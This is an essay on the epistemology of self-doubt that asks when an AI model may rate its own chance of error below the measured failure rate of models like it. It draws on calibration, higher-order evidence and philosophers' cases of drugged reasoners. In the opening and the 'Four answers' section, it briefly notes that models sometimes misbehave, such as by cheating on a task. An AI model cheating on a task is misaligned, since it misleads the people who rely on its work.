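# When may an AI exempt itself from the known failure rates of models like it?

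## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and agents, make mistakes at rates that researchers can measure. They give false answers, misjudge the quality of their own work and sometimes misbehave, for instance by cheating on a task. Published measurements end up in the text used to train later models, and users can paste them into prompts, so a model can have information about how often models in general go wrong. Should it apply those figures to itself? The question is new for AI, but epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked it about people. A doctor or an eyewitness who hears how often doctors or eyewitnesses are mistaken faces the same question.

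Suppose researchers asked models of a certain class 100 factual questions, and the models got 20 wrong. A new model of the same class knows this result. It works out an answer to another question of the same sort and is sure of it. Should it put its chance of being wrong at 20%, or lower?

Both replies have some merit. The 20 wrong answers came from models much like this one, and some of those models were presumably sure as well. But the 20% figure is the same for every question, and the new model can see the particular question it has to answer.

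### A rate and a single answer

A *failure rate* is the share of cases of a stated kind in which a model gets it wrong or misbehaves. Applying one to a new case requires choosing a *reference class*, the group of models and tasks whose record will count. The *class rate* is the failure rate measured over that group. Many of the wrong answers it counts are *hallucinations*, which are fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources. Measured hallucination rates differ enormously between models and between sets of questions, so the class rate of 20% used here is only a convenient round number.

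The class rate describes 100 answers taken together and does not by itself determine the probability that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of the questions asked for the capitals of countries, and the models missed 2 of them. The other 50 asked for the birth dates of minor officials, and the models missed 18. The overall rate is still 20%, but it is 4% for capitals and 36% for birth dates. A model that gives itself a 20% chance of error on a question about a capital is not taking the type of question into account.

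The class can be narrowed further. Capitals of small countries may be harder than capitals of large ones, and capitals that have moved may be harder still. Each narrower class has its own failure rate but contains fewer cases, so the estimate of that rate is less reliable. The narrowest class contains only the answer itself, and its failure rate is either 0 or 100%, but nobody knows which in advance. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. If the model knew the overall rate and nothing that set this question apart from the others, 20% would be the sensible estimate, but it usually knows more than that.

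A model makes an *exemption* when it assigns itself a lower chance of failure in a given case than the class rate. It can consistently do this even if it is no better than its class overall. If it would get 20 in 100 answers wrong, like the rest, it can still give one answer a 5% chance of being wrong, as long as it puts enough other answers above 20% to keep the average at 20%.

A model that exempts itself on all such questions is making a much bigger claim, that its overall failure rate is below that of its class. This may well be true, since new models are often better than old ones. But the evidence has to concern the model as a whole, such as its own results on a comparable test. The easiness of one question isn't enough. The models in a class also can't all be right to make this claim. If they all put their chance of error at 5% on every question, they would together expect 5 mistakes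 in 100 answers but make 20.

A model can easily go from exempting single answers from the known failure rates to exempting itself as a whole. If it treats being sure of an answer as grounds for an exemption, and it is sure of nearly every answer, it will exempt nearly all of them.

### Scoring confidence

A model that exempts only some of its answers from a known failure rate needs a way to decide which ones. An *internal signal* is a state of the model, such as its confidence, that varies from case to case and may correlate with the correctness of its answers. Researchers can check whether it does, and they look for two properties in particular.

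*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach to self-doubt built on this idea, in which people treat themselves as measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. But a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, it might give 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and get 80 right.

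*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both properties in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. For the model that always states 80%, each right answer costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one costs 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. Here is how that compares with two other ways of stating confidence about the same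 80 right and 20 wrong answers:

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | No | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 90% on 80 answers (72 right), 40% on 20 answers (8 right) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.12 |

A model gets 0.16 by applying the class rate to every answer. This requires no self-knowledge, so 0.16 is the score to beat. A model that is totally confident in every answer does worse. The model in the last row does better by exempting itself on 80 answers and putting its chance of error on the other 20 at 60%, three times the class rate. An outside observer might be able to sort the answers just as well by looking at the questions. If the model has information about itself that such an observer cannot obtain equally well, it has *privileged access*.

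### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The failure rate of 20 in 100 is evidence about how reliable the model's reasoning is, not about the question it is trying to answer. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*. For example, if the question is about the capital of Australia, the failure rate of language models is no reason to prefer Canberra to Sydney.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot called Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know if her fuel will last to Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other, say to degree 0.99. She calculates that she has enough fuel, and the readings do support that conclusion. Then she checks her altitude, which puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the sufferer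 feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time.

It would be reckless of Aisha to head out over the Pacific as if nothing had happened. The puzzle is why, since the oxygen in her blood has nothing to do with the fuel in her tank, and her readings support the same conclusion as before. The philosopher David Christensen points out that the warning matters only to the person it is about, so a colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to doubt the answer. Joshua DiPaolo adds that if Aisha had concluded that she was short of fuel, the warning would have given her just as much reason to doubt that. Similarly, the class rate gives the new model a reason to doubt whichever answer it has reached, but gives none to a reader who has looked the answer up.

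Aisha might argue that the altitude has not affected her, because the readings show that there is enough fuel and she concluded that there is enough. Most people find this absurd, and many philosophers explain why with a principle called *Independence*, which says that one must not use a piece of reasoning to judge whether that same reasoning is reliable. It would be even worse if Aisha did this on every flight and counted each unchecked conclusion as a success, because she could then cite her record to dismiss the idea that she was ever impaired. *Bootstrapping* is certifying one's own reliability by counting one's own unchecked judgments as successes.

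The pilot's position differs from the model's in two ways. First, a 50% success rate on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so if Aisha adopts that rate she has no opinion left, whereas a model that adopts a 20% chance of error is still 80% confident. Second, Aisha's feeling of clarity is worthless as a signal because, as hypoxia is described, impaired pilots have it too. Nothing in the model's case settles whether its confidence is also worthless. A closer human parallel may be the eyewitness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who saw a murder at close range, is confident that the culprit is number three in the line-up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. Overconfident people are too sure on average, but they may still be right more often when they are surer.

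The model cannot consistently accept a 20% chance that this answer is wrong and remain sure of it. Suppose it is 99% confident that the answer is right, and knows that it is. It then gives a 1% probability to the answer being wrong, so if it also accepts the 20%, it has assigned two different probabilities to the same thing. The conflict goes away only if the model does not know how confident it is, and then it would be badly placed to correct itself. A model that remains sure is therefore claiming an exemption, even if it never says so.

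### Special pleading

Exemptions look suspicious because people so often claim them for bad reasons. *Special pleading* is the fallacy of claiming an exception to a general rule without a relevant difference. Fallacy Files' *Special Pleading* describes the pattern as arguing that Xs are generally Ys, but that this X is not a Y because of some characteristic that in fact has no bearing on the matter. In the site's example, the president of a police union in Suffolk County, New York, said that officers should extend other officers and their families the "courtesy" of not ticketing them. An officer chasing a suspect has a good reason to break the speed limit, but an officer driving home has no more reason than anyone else, and neither do the officer's relatives.

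People who plead specially seldom ask for an exception just because of who they are. They point to a real difference between themselves and others, but mistakenly treat it as relevant. For the model, the obvious difference to point to is its confidence. Whether that is relevant depends on the 20 wrong answers. If the models that gave them were just as confident as the models that gave the 80 right ones, confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the new model is in the position of the officer driving home. If the wrong answers mostly came with hesitation, confidence is a good reason for an exception.

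A model can also go wrong by refusing to exempt itself, so neither choice is a safe default. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of Accident* gives the example of someone who concludes that Tweety the penguin can fly because penguins are birds and birds normally fly. The fallacy is applying a rule of thumb to an obvious exception. A model that insisted on a 20% chance of error for "What is two plus two?" would be making much the same mistake.

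The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum named a related failing in the title of his 1962 article "The Self-Excepting Fallacy". *Maurice Mandelbaum as a Gestalt Philosopher* (Verstegen 2000) explains the fallacy through Mandelbaum's criticism of David Hume's scepticism. The sceptic tries to justify doubt using prior beliefs, and needs those beliefs to survive the doubt. Relativists about truth are open to a similar charge. They hold that every truth is relative to some framework of concepts or beliefs, but are tempted to treat that thesis as absolutely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* (2003) objects that nobody has given a principled reason for exempting only this thesis.

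A relativist who exempts one truth from the claim that all truths are relative contradicts that claim. But a model can believe its answer is correct without contradicting a 20% error rate for models like it, because that rate implies that most answers are right. It still needs a reason for this belief that the models that answered wrongly could not equally have given.

### Four answers

People disagree about what would count as such a reason. Three of the four main answers apply directly to the case of the 100 questions. The other concerns misbehaviour, where the failure would be something the model chose to do.

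- The model should put its chance of error at 20%, because its grounds for thinking itself an exception come from the very reasoning that the class rate calls into question.
- If the model's reasoning about the question is in fact sound, it should be as confident as that reasoning warrants, whatever the record of other models.
- The model may go below 20% as far as a tested signal supports, meaning a signal that has separated right answers from wrong ones when somebody other than the model did the marking.
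- When the outcome is the model's own choice, such as whether to cheat on a task, it should set the statistics aside and decide what to do, because a choice is something to make and not something to predict.

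## The case for applying the class rate to oneself

The case for a model applying the class rate to itself starts by treating the model's judgments as instrument readings. If a greenhouse thermometer gives the right temperature on four days out of five, a gardener who reads 19 degrees on it, and has nothing else to go on, should be 80% confident that the greenhouse is at 19 degrees. A bright, steady display shouldn't make the gardener any more confident.

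People treat each other as instruments when they use someone's beliefs as a more or less reliable sign of the facts. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether they should treat themselves the same way. The new model would surely treat another model of its class as an instrument and, given only that model's answer, put the chance that the answer is right at 80%. Its own answer comes from the same kind of system, so it needs a reason to trust that answer more than the other model's.

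White turned the idea into a rule, though without fully endorsing it. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, call it *Guess Calibration*. Under this rule, if someone concludes that P, their credence in P (their degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) should equal their prior expected reliability about P.

*Reliability* here means a model's tendency to get things right, which can differ from its score on any one test. The new model's 80 right answers out of 100 are therefore only evidence about its reliability.

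*Expected* reliability is the average of the possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the new model assigns equal probability to being right 80% of the time, like its predecessors, and being right 90% of the time because of better training. Its expected reliability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, so it should be 85% confident in its answer.

*Prior* means that the model sets its confidence without relying on its reasoning about the question. It can still use information about its situation, including what kind of question it faces. Given the earlier failure rates of 4% for capitals and 36% for birth dates, it should be 96% confident about a capital and 64% confident about a birth date. The 4% is itself a class rate, so using it is not special pleading. But if the model works out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, it can't use that conclusion as a reason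 to raise its confidence in the answer above 96%.

### Why reasoning cannot vouch for itself

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen defends forbidding this last step, even when the reasoning is good, with the case of Alicia. A reliable source tells her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or both of the Lumpkin twins, Layla and Lola, were. Alicia correctly concludes, with 99% confidence, that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. Then she learns that someone had slipped her a drug that disrupts this sort of reasoning. When she had taken it before, 30% of her highly confident conclusions were wrong, even though she felt clear-headed.

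Christensen thinks she should drop to about 70%. She could try to avoid this by arguing as follows:

1. What the source told me is true.
2. It follows that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was.
3. That is what I concluded.
4. So the drug did not affect my reasoning today.

Every step but the last is correct, but the argument is worthless because step 2 repeats the reasoning that the drug threw into doubt. Alicia should instead regard herself as a measuring device and ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition has become highly confident of it.

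The 30% is Alicia's failure rate when she is highly confident, so she can't exempt herself from it by pointing out that she is highly confident now. The rate of 20 wrong answers in 100 is less precise, because it mixes answers that models were sure of with answers they hesitated over. The argument for applying a class rate is strongest when the rate comes from answers given with the same confidence as the answer being judged. If models get 20% of even their most confident answers wrong, the new model, like Alicia, can't exempt itself by citing its confidence.

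Alicia's argument breaks the Independence principle, which covers any evidence about how reliable one's thinking is, such as evidence of drugs, tiredness or a friend's disagreement. *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) uses a pair of mathematics tests to show what the principle explains.

In the first test, a student knows that the right answers were distributed at random among the letters A to E. Before reading question 8, she thinks answer C, "15", has a 20% chance of being right. Once she reads that the question asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3), she can set the 20% aside and be almost certain of C. In the second test, she has to fill in the answer herself and arrives at 15. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get four out of five such problems wrong while feeling clear-headed, and that her own past record under it is just as bad. Her confidence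 in 15 should fall to around 20%.

In both tests she has a calculation that proves the answer is 15 and a statistic that points to 20%. The calculation overrides the statistic in the first test but not in the second. Christensen says she can't use the calculation to dismiss the second statistic because that statistic concerns her ability to do the calculation.

A failure rate for models is like the statistic in the second test, because it measures how well similar models handle the details of a case. This answers the natural complaint that class rates ignore those details, which are normally a better guide than a general statistic.

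The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued that these results don't require Independence, because it is enough that people should believe what their total evidence supports. Christensen replies that the student's total evidence includes a problem whose answer has to be 15, so something must explain why she should still doubt that answer, and Independence provides an explanation.

### What the principle allows

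Independence would be absurd if it forbade people to consider at all how they reached their conclusions. Suppose two friends add up the same short list of numbers several times, with pencil and calculator, and one gets 17 while the other says 13. The first friend shouldn't lose much confidence. Critics of Independence say she rejects 13 simply because the answer is 17, which is the reasoning in dispute.

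Christensen replies that she has better grounds, because she knows that she checked repeatedly, feels well and isn't joking, and she doesn't know any of this about her friend. She could have said before seeing the numbers that someone in her position would probably be right. Independence permits this because she is relying on facts about her reasoning, not on its being correct. Likewise, a model may take into account that it checked an answer twice, if such answers have a better record.

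Christensen tests the distinction with a multiple-choice exam that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. A student avoids what seems to be a decoy, but his equally able friend picks it. The student can reasonably conclude that his friend was fooled. Now suppose that the exam contains just as many double decoys, which are right answers that look like decoys, and that the friend was right in half of their past disagreements of this kind. The student has the same insight, for the same mathematical reasons, but it no longer justifies dismissing his friend's answer. Only the track record has changed, so the track record must have justified his confidence in the first case. I think this is the best argument against a model's claim that it can simply see that its answer is right.

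### The trouble with stating it precisely

Christensen admits that nobody has yet found a satisfactory precise formulation of Independence. The obvious formulation, which tells people to set aside the evidence they reasoned from, excludes too much. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and disagree, and one knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens. If the bill contains three sevens, that is relevant to who is right, but she can only know this by looking at the bill, which is the evidence they both reasoned from. So Christensen proposes setting aside only the direct support that the evidence gives to the conclusion.

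Another difficulty is that people often learn about their unreliability before they consider a question, so they have no initial confidence to correct. A model that learned the failure rates from its training data is in this position. In his latest version, Christensen therefore imagines a relevantly similar thinker who responds to the direct evidence, and asks how likely that thinker's conclusion is to be true. For a model, the answer depends on which other models are relevantly similar.

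The hardest cases are those in which people have reason to doubt both their judgment and their assessment of that judgment. Christensen's example is Isaac, who is convinced that his country's president is a habitual liar, but also knows that he loathes the man. His loathing may distort his view of the president and his view of how fair-minded he is being. Models have a similar problem if they misjudge their own work as well as the questions. Christensen thinks that Isaac should be less confident than if he could trust his self-assessment, but does not know how to calculate how much less, or where the doubts would end. This gap in the theory does not justify ignoring the doubts.

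### The doctor who marks his own work

A thinker who ignores Independence can turn a bad record into a perfect one. Sliwa and Horowitz show how with Anton, an anaesthetist. The chef at his hospital confesses to having put mind-altering mushrooms in his frittata, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. Suppose Anton believes the chef but continues to trust his own calculations. With ten patients, the process goes like this:

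1. Anton works out a dose for each patient and is highly confident of each one.
2. Since he is confident that each dose is right, he counts each as a success. His record is ten out of ten.
3. He had expected about six. A doctor with a 60% chance of being right each time would get all ten right only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).
4. He concludes that he is much more reliable than the chef said, and that the mushrooms can't have affected him.

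This is bootstrapping, because Anton never checked a dose against anything except his own opinion. A severely impaired doctor who felt equally confident would have produced the same perfect record, so the record is no evidence of reliability. In the original story, the chef is mistaken, the mushrooms are harmless and every dose is correct. Anton's conclusion is therefore true, but he still has no good reason to believe it.

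Guess Calibration blocks the process at the first step. If Anton is only 60% confident in each dose, he expects about six out of ten to be right, as the chef's figure predicts, so there is no surprising success to explain. The new model could make Anton's mistake by giving 100 answers with 99% confidence in each, counting about 99 of them as correct, and concluding that it is far better than a class that gets 80 right. Alicia's argument about the birthdays makes the same mistake from a single case.

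The bootstrapping argument shows that a thinker can't ignore evidence of unreliability, but not that Guess Calibration is the right response to it. Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a different rule that also blocks bootstrapping, because under Guess Calibration a doctor who misread the evidence counts as no less rational than one who read it correctly.

### People who hear the figure and don't apply it

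People are also very bad at deciding when they are exceptions to the class rate, which is a practical reason to stick to it. Psychologists have found that most people overrate their friendliness, leadership and driving. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, describes reading this research, finding it convincing and seeing no reason to think himself an exception. He should have lowered his opinion of himself, but the studies stopped affecting it as soon as he turned to making dinner or writing a paper. He remarks that if he had learned that people overestimate the time they spend in lifts, he would easily have corrected his own estimate.

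In separate experiments, Emily Pronin and colleagues and James Friedrich told participants that people tend to overrate themselves. The participants agreed that other people's self-assessments were inflated, but insisted that their own had been realistic or even too modest.

Elga considers three excuses for not correcting one's self-assessment, and a model could try a version of each. The first is that the evidence is merely statistical and doesn't apply to a particular case. But a pilot who hears in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high should lower his estimate of his altitude. The second is that people choose standards that suit them, so that cautious drivers think good driving means caution. This explains some of the overrating found in studies, but not why people overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness. The third is that the studies were about other people,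 often undergraduates. But managers overrate themselves too, and in one survey 94% of college professors said their work was above average. A new model has a better version of this third excuse, since the published figures may describe older and weaker models.

People can overestimate their ability even when they have good information about it. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey and a replication, covering 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players had official Elo ratings calculated from their results, but on average they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than an opponent would score about 63% against them.

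According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high. Players with average ratings expected to win six out of ten games against equally rated opponents. Some may have been underrated, because a rating reflects past results and can lag behind an improving player's skill. But a year later, about nine in ten of the overconfident players had still not reached the rating they thought they deserved.

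The chess study rules out two of Elga's excuses, because the players could not choose their own standard and the figures they rejected were about them personally. If people explain away even their own results, their feeling that a group's failure rate doesn't apply to them is very weak evidence that it doesn't. This is a stronger argument against a thinker exempting itself entirely than against it exempting single answers, since a player who overrates herself by 89 points may still know which of her moves were doubtful. The studies are also about people, who enjoy thinking well of themselves, so they don't show whether models are overconfident.

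### Can anyone coherently believe they are unreliable?

A more technical objection is that applying a failure rate to oneself seems to require contradictory beliefs. The clearest example is what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls *anti-expertise*. An anti-expert about a claim either believes it when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and knows that she believes it. To think herself an anti-expert about the rain, she would also have to believe that it is not raining. If she instead knows that she doesn't believe it is raining, she would have to believe that it is. She can't consistently think herself an anti-expert in either case, though she can think it of her neighbour.

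A model that is wrong 20% of the time is nowhere near being an anti-expert, but the problem also arises for milder self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, by Sherrilyn Roush, shows this with an inequality labelled "I'm not perfect". Here P stands for a person's degree of confidence and q for any claim:

P[(P(q) > 0.99 and q is false) or (P(q) < 0.01 and q is true)] > 0.05

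She thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is badly wrong about q, either because she is almost sure of it when it is false or because she has almost ruled it out when it is true. Suppose she is more than 99% confident of q and knows that she is.

1. She knows that her confidence is not below 1%, so she can rule out the second possibility.
2. She knows that her confidence is above 99%, so the first possibility comes down to q being false.
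3. The inequality therefore means that she gives more than a 5% chance to q being false.
4. She must then be less than 95% confident of q, which contradicts her being more than 99% confident.

The same happens with any figure larger than the chance she gives to q being false, including the new model's 20%.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, hold that someone in this position should revise the belief about q. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells their story of a geologist, Professor X, who learns from Professor Z's record that Z's opinions about geology are highly inaccurate, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. She should change those opinions, and then she no longer needs to think of herself as an anti-expert. Similarly, if the model lowers its confidence to 80%, it can accept a 20% chance of error without contradiction.

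Egan and Elga distinguish this from merely learning that one's judgment is unreliable. If models got a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong 70% of the time, a model that applied that rate to itself would have to switch to the opposite answer.

Roush objects that this gives the geologist no reason to revise her opinions, since she never believes that her current ones are unreliable. Egan and Elga say that she believes she *has been* an anti-expert, but a fault she attributes only to her past self is no reason to change what she thinks now. Roush argues that this leaves her with three bad options. She can call herself unreliable and revise, which is incoherent; revise without calling herself unreliable, which is unjustified; or leave her opinions alone, which ignores the evidence.

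One response is that a little incoherence may be worth it. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people, as opposed to ideal reasoners, are sometimes more rational for believing that they are anti-experts. Another response is to question whether people know their own degrees of confidence. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a hidden credence of 1 in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. Millions of people may have the same credence, so even if he has it, he should put the chance that he is the Messiah below one in a million. He is applying a class rate to himself, and he can do so coherently because he isn't certain what his credence is. But this doesn't help much with ordinary beliefs, because, as Roush points out, the contradiction remains when people know their own confidence well but imperfectly.

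Guess Calibration suggests a better response, because it separates the conclusion a thinker reaches from the confidence it should have in that conclusion. The new model can believe that its present way of reasoning gives wrong answers 20% of the time, notice that this reasoning has given the answer Canberra, and be 80% confident in Canberra. These beliefs are consistent, and the belief about its present reasoning provides the reason Roush says is missing. If the model knew the failure rate before it saw the question, it never had to be 99% confident.

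But the model could just as coherently stay 99% confident and deny that its present reasoning has a 20% failure rate. Coherence only rules out accepting that rate while staying 99% confident. The case for choosing the class rate rests on Independence, under which the model can't defend the denial by pointing out that the answer is Canberra.

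## The case for trusting sound reasoning despite the rate

Under Guess Calibration, a model gets no credit for reasoning well about a question. Sliwa and Horowitz illustrate this by giving Anton, the anaesthetist who ate the suspect frittata, a colleague called Anna. Both have the same information about the patient, which strongly supports dose B. Anton correctly concludes that B is right, but Anna misreads the evidence and concludes that A is. The chef then tells them both that doctors in their state choose the right dose only 60% of the time.

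If Anton becomes 60% confident in B and Anna becomes 60% confident in A, they are equally rational under Guess Calibration, although only Anton understood the evidence. The same problem arises outside the mushroom case. Suppose a forecaster with a spotless record has data that make rain 80% likely, but she misreads them for the first time and becomes 80% confident that it will stay dry. Her expected reliability is 80%, so under this rule her confidence is exactly right.

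Some philosophers conclude that people should believe what their evidence supports, however often people like them go wrong. They point out that the chef's confession changes nothing about the patient. The argument is clearest when the evidence logically settles the question. Alicia worked out a fact about birthdays and then learned that someone had drugged her. What her source told her still entails her conclusion, because learning about the drug doesn't remove a premise. If people should believe what their evidence entails, Alicia should keep her belief. But many philosophers think she should become less sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if both views are right, rationality requires her to break one of its own requirements.

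Philosophers who think a sound reasoner may keep his belief disagree about how confident he should be that his evidence supports it. On the *right-reasons view*, Anton should stay confident both that B is the right dose and that his evidence supports B. On the *level-splitting view*, he should stay confident in B but be only 60% confident that his evidence supports it.

### Right reasons

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends the right-reasons view with the case of Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and work on the same problem. Greg gets it right and Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum thinks Greg should not change his mind at all when they discover that they disagree.

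He argues from what he calls the Akratic Principle, which most philosophers accept. It says that it is never rational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. The core of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the figures require Greg to believe his answer, but other people's testimony makes it rational for him to think that he is forbidden to believe it.
2. If he gives up the answer, he lacks a belief that rationality requires.
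3. If he keeps the answer, he holds a belief that he thinks rationality forbids, which violates the Akratic Principle.
4. He is irrational either way, so the supposition must be false.

Titelbaum generalizes this as the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." On this view, misleading evidence can make a false belief about the weather rational, but not a false belief about what a body of evidence requires people to believe.

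Titelbaum says the strongest objection to his view is that Greg should give in if enough experts tell him he is wrong. He admits that it feels preposterous for Greg to hold out against a thousand people who are much better at arithmetic. But he replies that if they could rationally persuade Greg, Greg would come to believe that the figures had required a different answer all along, and the Fixed Point Thesis rules that out. He is willing to say that their testimony weakens Greg's justification, but not that it could ever justify the opposite answer.

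Schwarz gives a related argument. If some evidence entails a conclusion, it does so in every possible world, so the fact that it does has a probability of 1, which new evidence can't lower. It seems to follow that nobody can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. But the same reasoning gives every correct sum a probability of 1, and people who have added up a long column of figures still have good reason to check it. Standard probability theory describes a thinker who never makes logical mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how a fallible thinker should respond to evidence of its own mistakes.

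Other critics reject the thesis directly. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) starts from the platitude that a belief about any subject can be rational but mistaken, which would include beliefs about rationality.

Even if Titelbaum is right, his argument covers only some of a model's answers. He restricts his thesis to truths that people can know by reasoning alone, so it applies when a model works out a sum or a proof from premises in its prompt, but not when it recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A model recalling a fact relies on something like a memory, and logic doesn't determine whether a memory is accurate. The class rate for factual questions is ordinary evidence about how accurate such memories are, and a defender of right reasons has no cause to ignore it.

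### Level-splitting

Level-splitters think Anton has evidence about two subjects. The patient's age and weight are evidence about the dose, and the chef's confession is evidence about Anton's reasoning, so each should determine his belief about its own subject. The philosopher Brian Weatherson holds that someone in Anton's position should believe a claim and also believe that he has most reason not to believe it. Defenders of the view compare this to ethics, where someone may have a duty to do something but good reason to think she ought not to.

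Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) supports this position in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* by arguing that the alternative leads to a regress. Suppose a rule requires people to give up any belief when they have strong evidence that they formed it badly. In Anton's case, this rule conflicts with another, which requires him to believe what the medical evidence supports. A third rule could give priority to self-doubt. But Anton might then learn that the mushrooms also impair people's ability to apply that rule, and he would need a fourth.

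If the rules go on forever, a finite thinker probably couldn't be guided by them. If they stop at one that holds even when Anton has reason to doubt his use of it, then some rules are immune to self-doubt, and it is unclear why the rule about the medical evidence shouldn't be one of them. Lasonen-Aarnio also considers a single rule with every exception built in, but doubts that anyone could follow anything so complicated. One could also say that Anton will be irrational whatever he does, but then it is hard to explain why losing confidence seems better than keeping it. She concludes that a belief can be rational even if the believer has strong evidence that it isn't.

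Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of self-doubt escape her main argument. The regress also arises only if doubt spreads to every rule in turn, and the failure rate for a class of models usually raises narrower doubts. A 20% failure rate on factual questions gives a model little reason to doubt that it can subtract 20 from 100. The model can apply the rate without a further rule, at least until it learns that models are bad at applying rates.

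### Epistemic akrasia

Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, describes *epistemic akrasia* as, roughly, believing something while thinking it isn't the rational thing to believe. Level-splitters hold that epistemic akrasia can be rational.

Sophie Horowitz objects that this licenses absurd reasoning and behaviour. It lets Anton bootstrap his way to believing he has a perfect record, and it also affects how he treats the patient. In Sliwa and Horowitz's version, he tells the chef that his confidence in dose B is probably irrational, but that B is right, so someone should fetch the syringe. He might feel guilty as he reaches for it, but if he is confident in B, he should also think that giving B is the right thing to do.

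Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, mentions another of Horowitz's objections, that akratic people would bet on their own evidence being misleading. Anton, for example, knows that his kind of medical evidence, read correctly, always indicates the right dose. Suppose he is 99% confident in B but only 60% confident that his evidence supports B. He then gives a 40% chance to the evidence supporting A and a 1% chance to A being right. So he must give at least a 39% chance to the evidence supporting A while B is right, which he knows cannot happen.

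A level-splitting model would be in a similar position. If it is 99% sure of its answer but accepts a 20% chance that it reasoned badly, it must accept at least a 19% chance that it reasoned badly and still got the right answer. This is possible only if it expects bad reasoning to give the right answer at least 95% of the time. The model would also still be claiming an exemption for its answer, even though it accepts that its reasoning may be bad.

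Milder akrasia is harder to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chloe, who is looking at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but her eyesight isn't good enough to exclude 19 or 21. She should be most confident in the true position and less confident in its neighbours. Her confidence in 20 is therefore right if the hand is at 20 and too high if it is at 19 or 21. She can work out that this confidence may be too high and can't be too low, yet she should not lower it.

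Horowitz accepts akrasia in cases like this, where people can expect the rational belief to differ from the true one. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, argues that akrasia is never a fault in itself and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for some other reason. If he is right, Titelbaum's argument loses its main premise. Anton's level-splitting would still be a mistake, because he gives a 39% chance to something he knows is impossible.

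### A compromise that Anna can't use

Sliwa and Horowitz want to give Anton credit for reading the evidence correctly without letting him ignore the chef. They propose *Evidential Calibration*, which says that people's confidence in the option their evidence favours should equal their expected reliability in guessing it. Since the evidence favours B, both doctors should be 60% confident in B. The table compares what each view requires of them:

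| View | Anton, who concluded B | Anna, who concluded A |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Confident in B and that the evidence supports B | The same as Anton |
| Level-splitting | Confident in B, but only 60% confident that the evidence supports B | Confident in B, but 60% confident that the evidence supports A |
| Guess Calibration | 60% confident in B | 60% confident in A |
| Evidential Calibration | 60% confident in B | 60% confident in B |

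Evidential Calibration explains what Anna did wrong, but she can't use it to correct her mistake, because she would have to know which dose the evidence favours, and that is what she misjudged. If she tries, she will again conclude that the evidence favours A and become 60% confident in A, while Anton will become 60% confident in B. Guess Calibration would have given them the same confidence levels, so the two rules differ only as standards for evaluating the result.

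Christensen's earlier work suggests that we can judge Anna correctly without a new rule. Following Guess Calibration can be the right response to one piece of evidence, the chef's confession, without making up for an earlier mistake. Anna handled the confession well and the medical evidence badly, so her final belief is less rational than Anton's.

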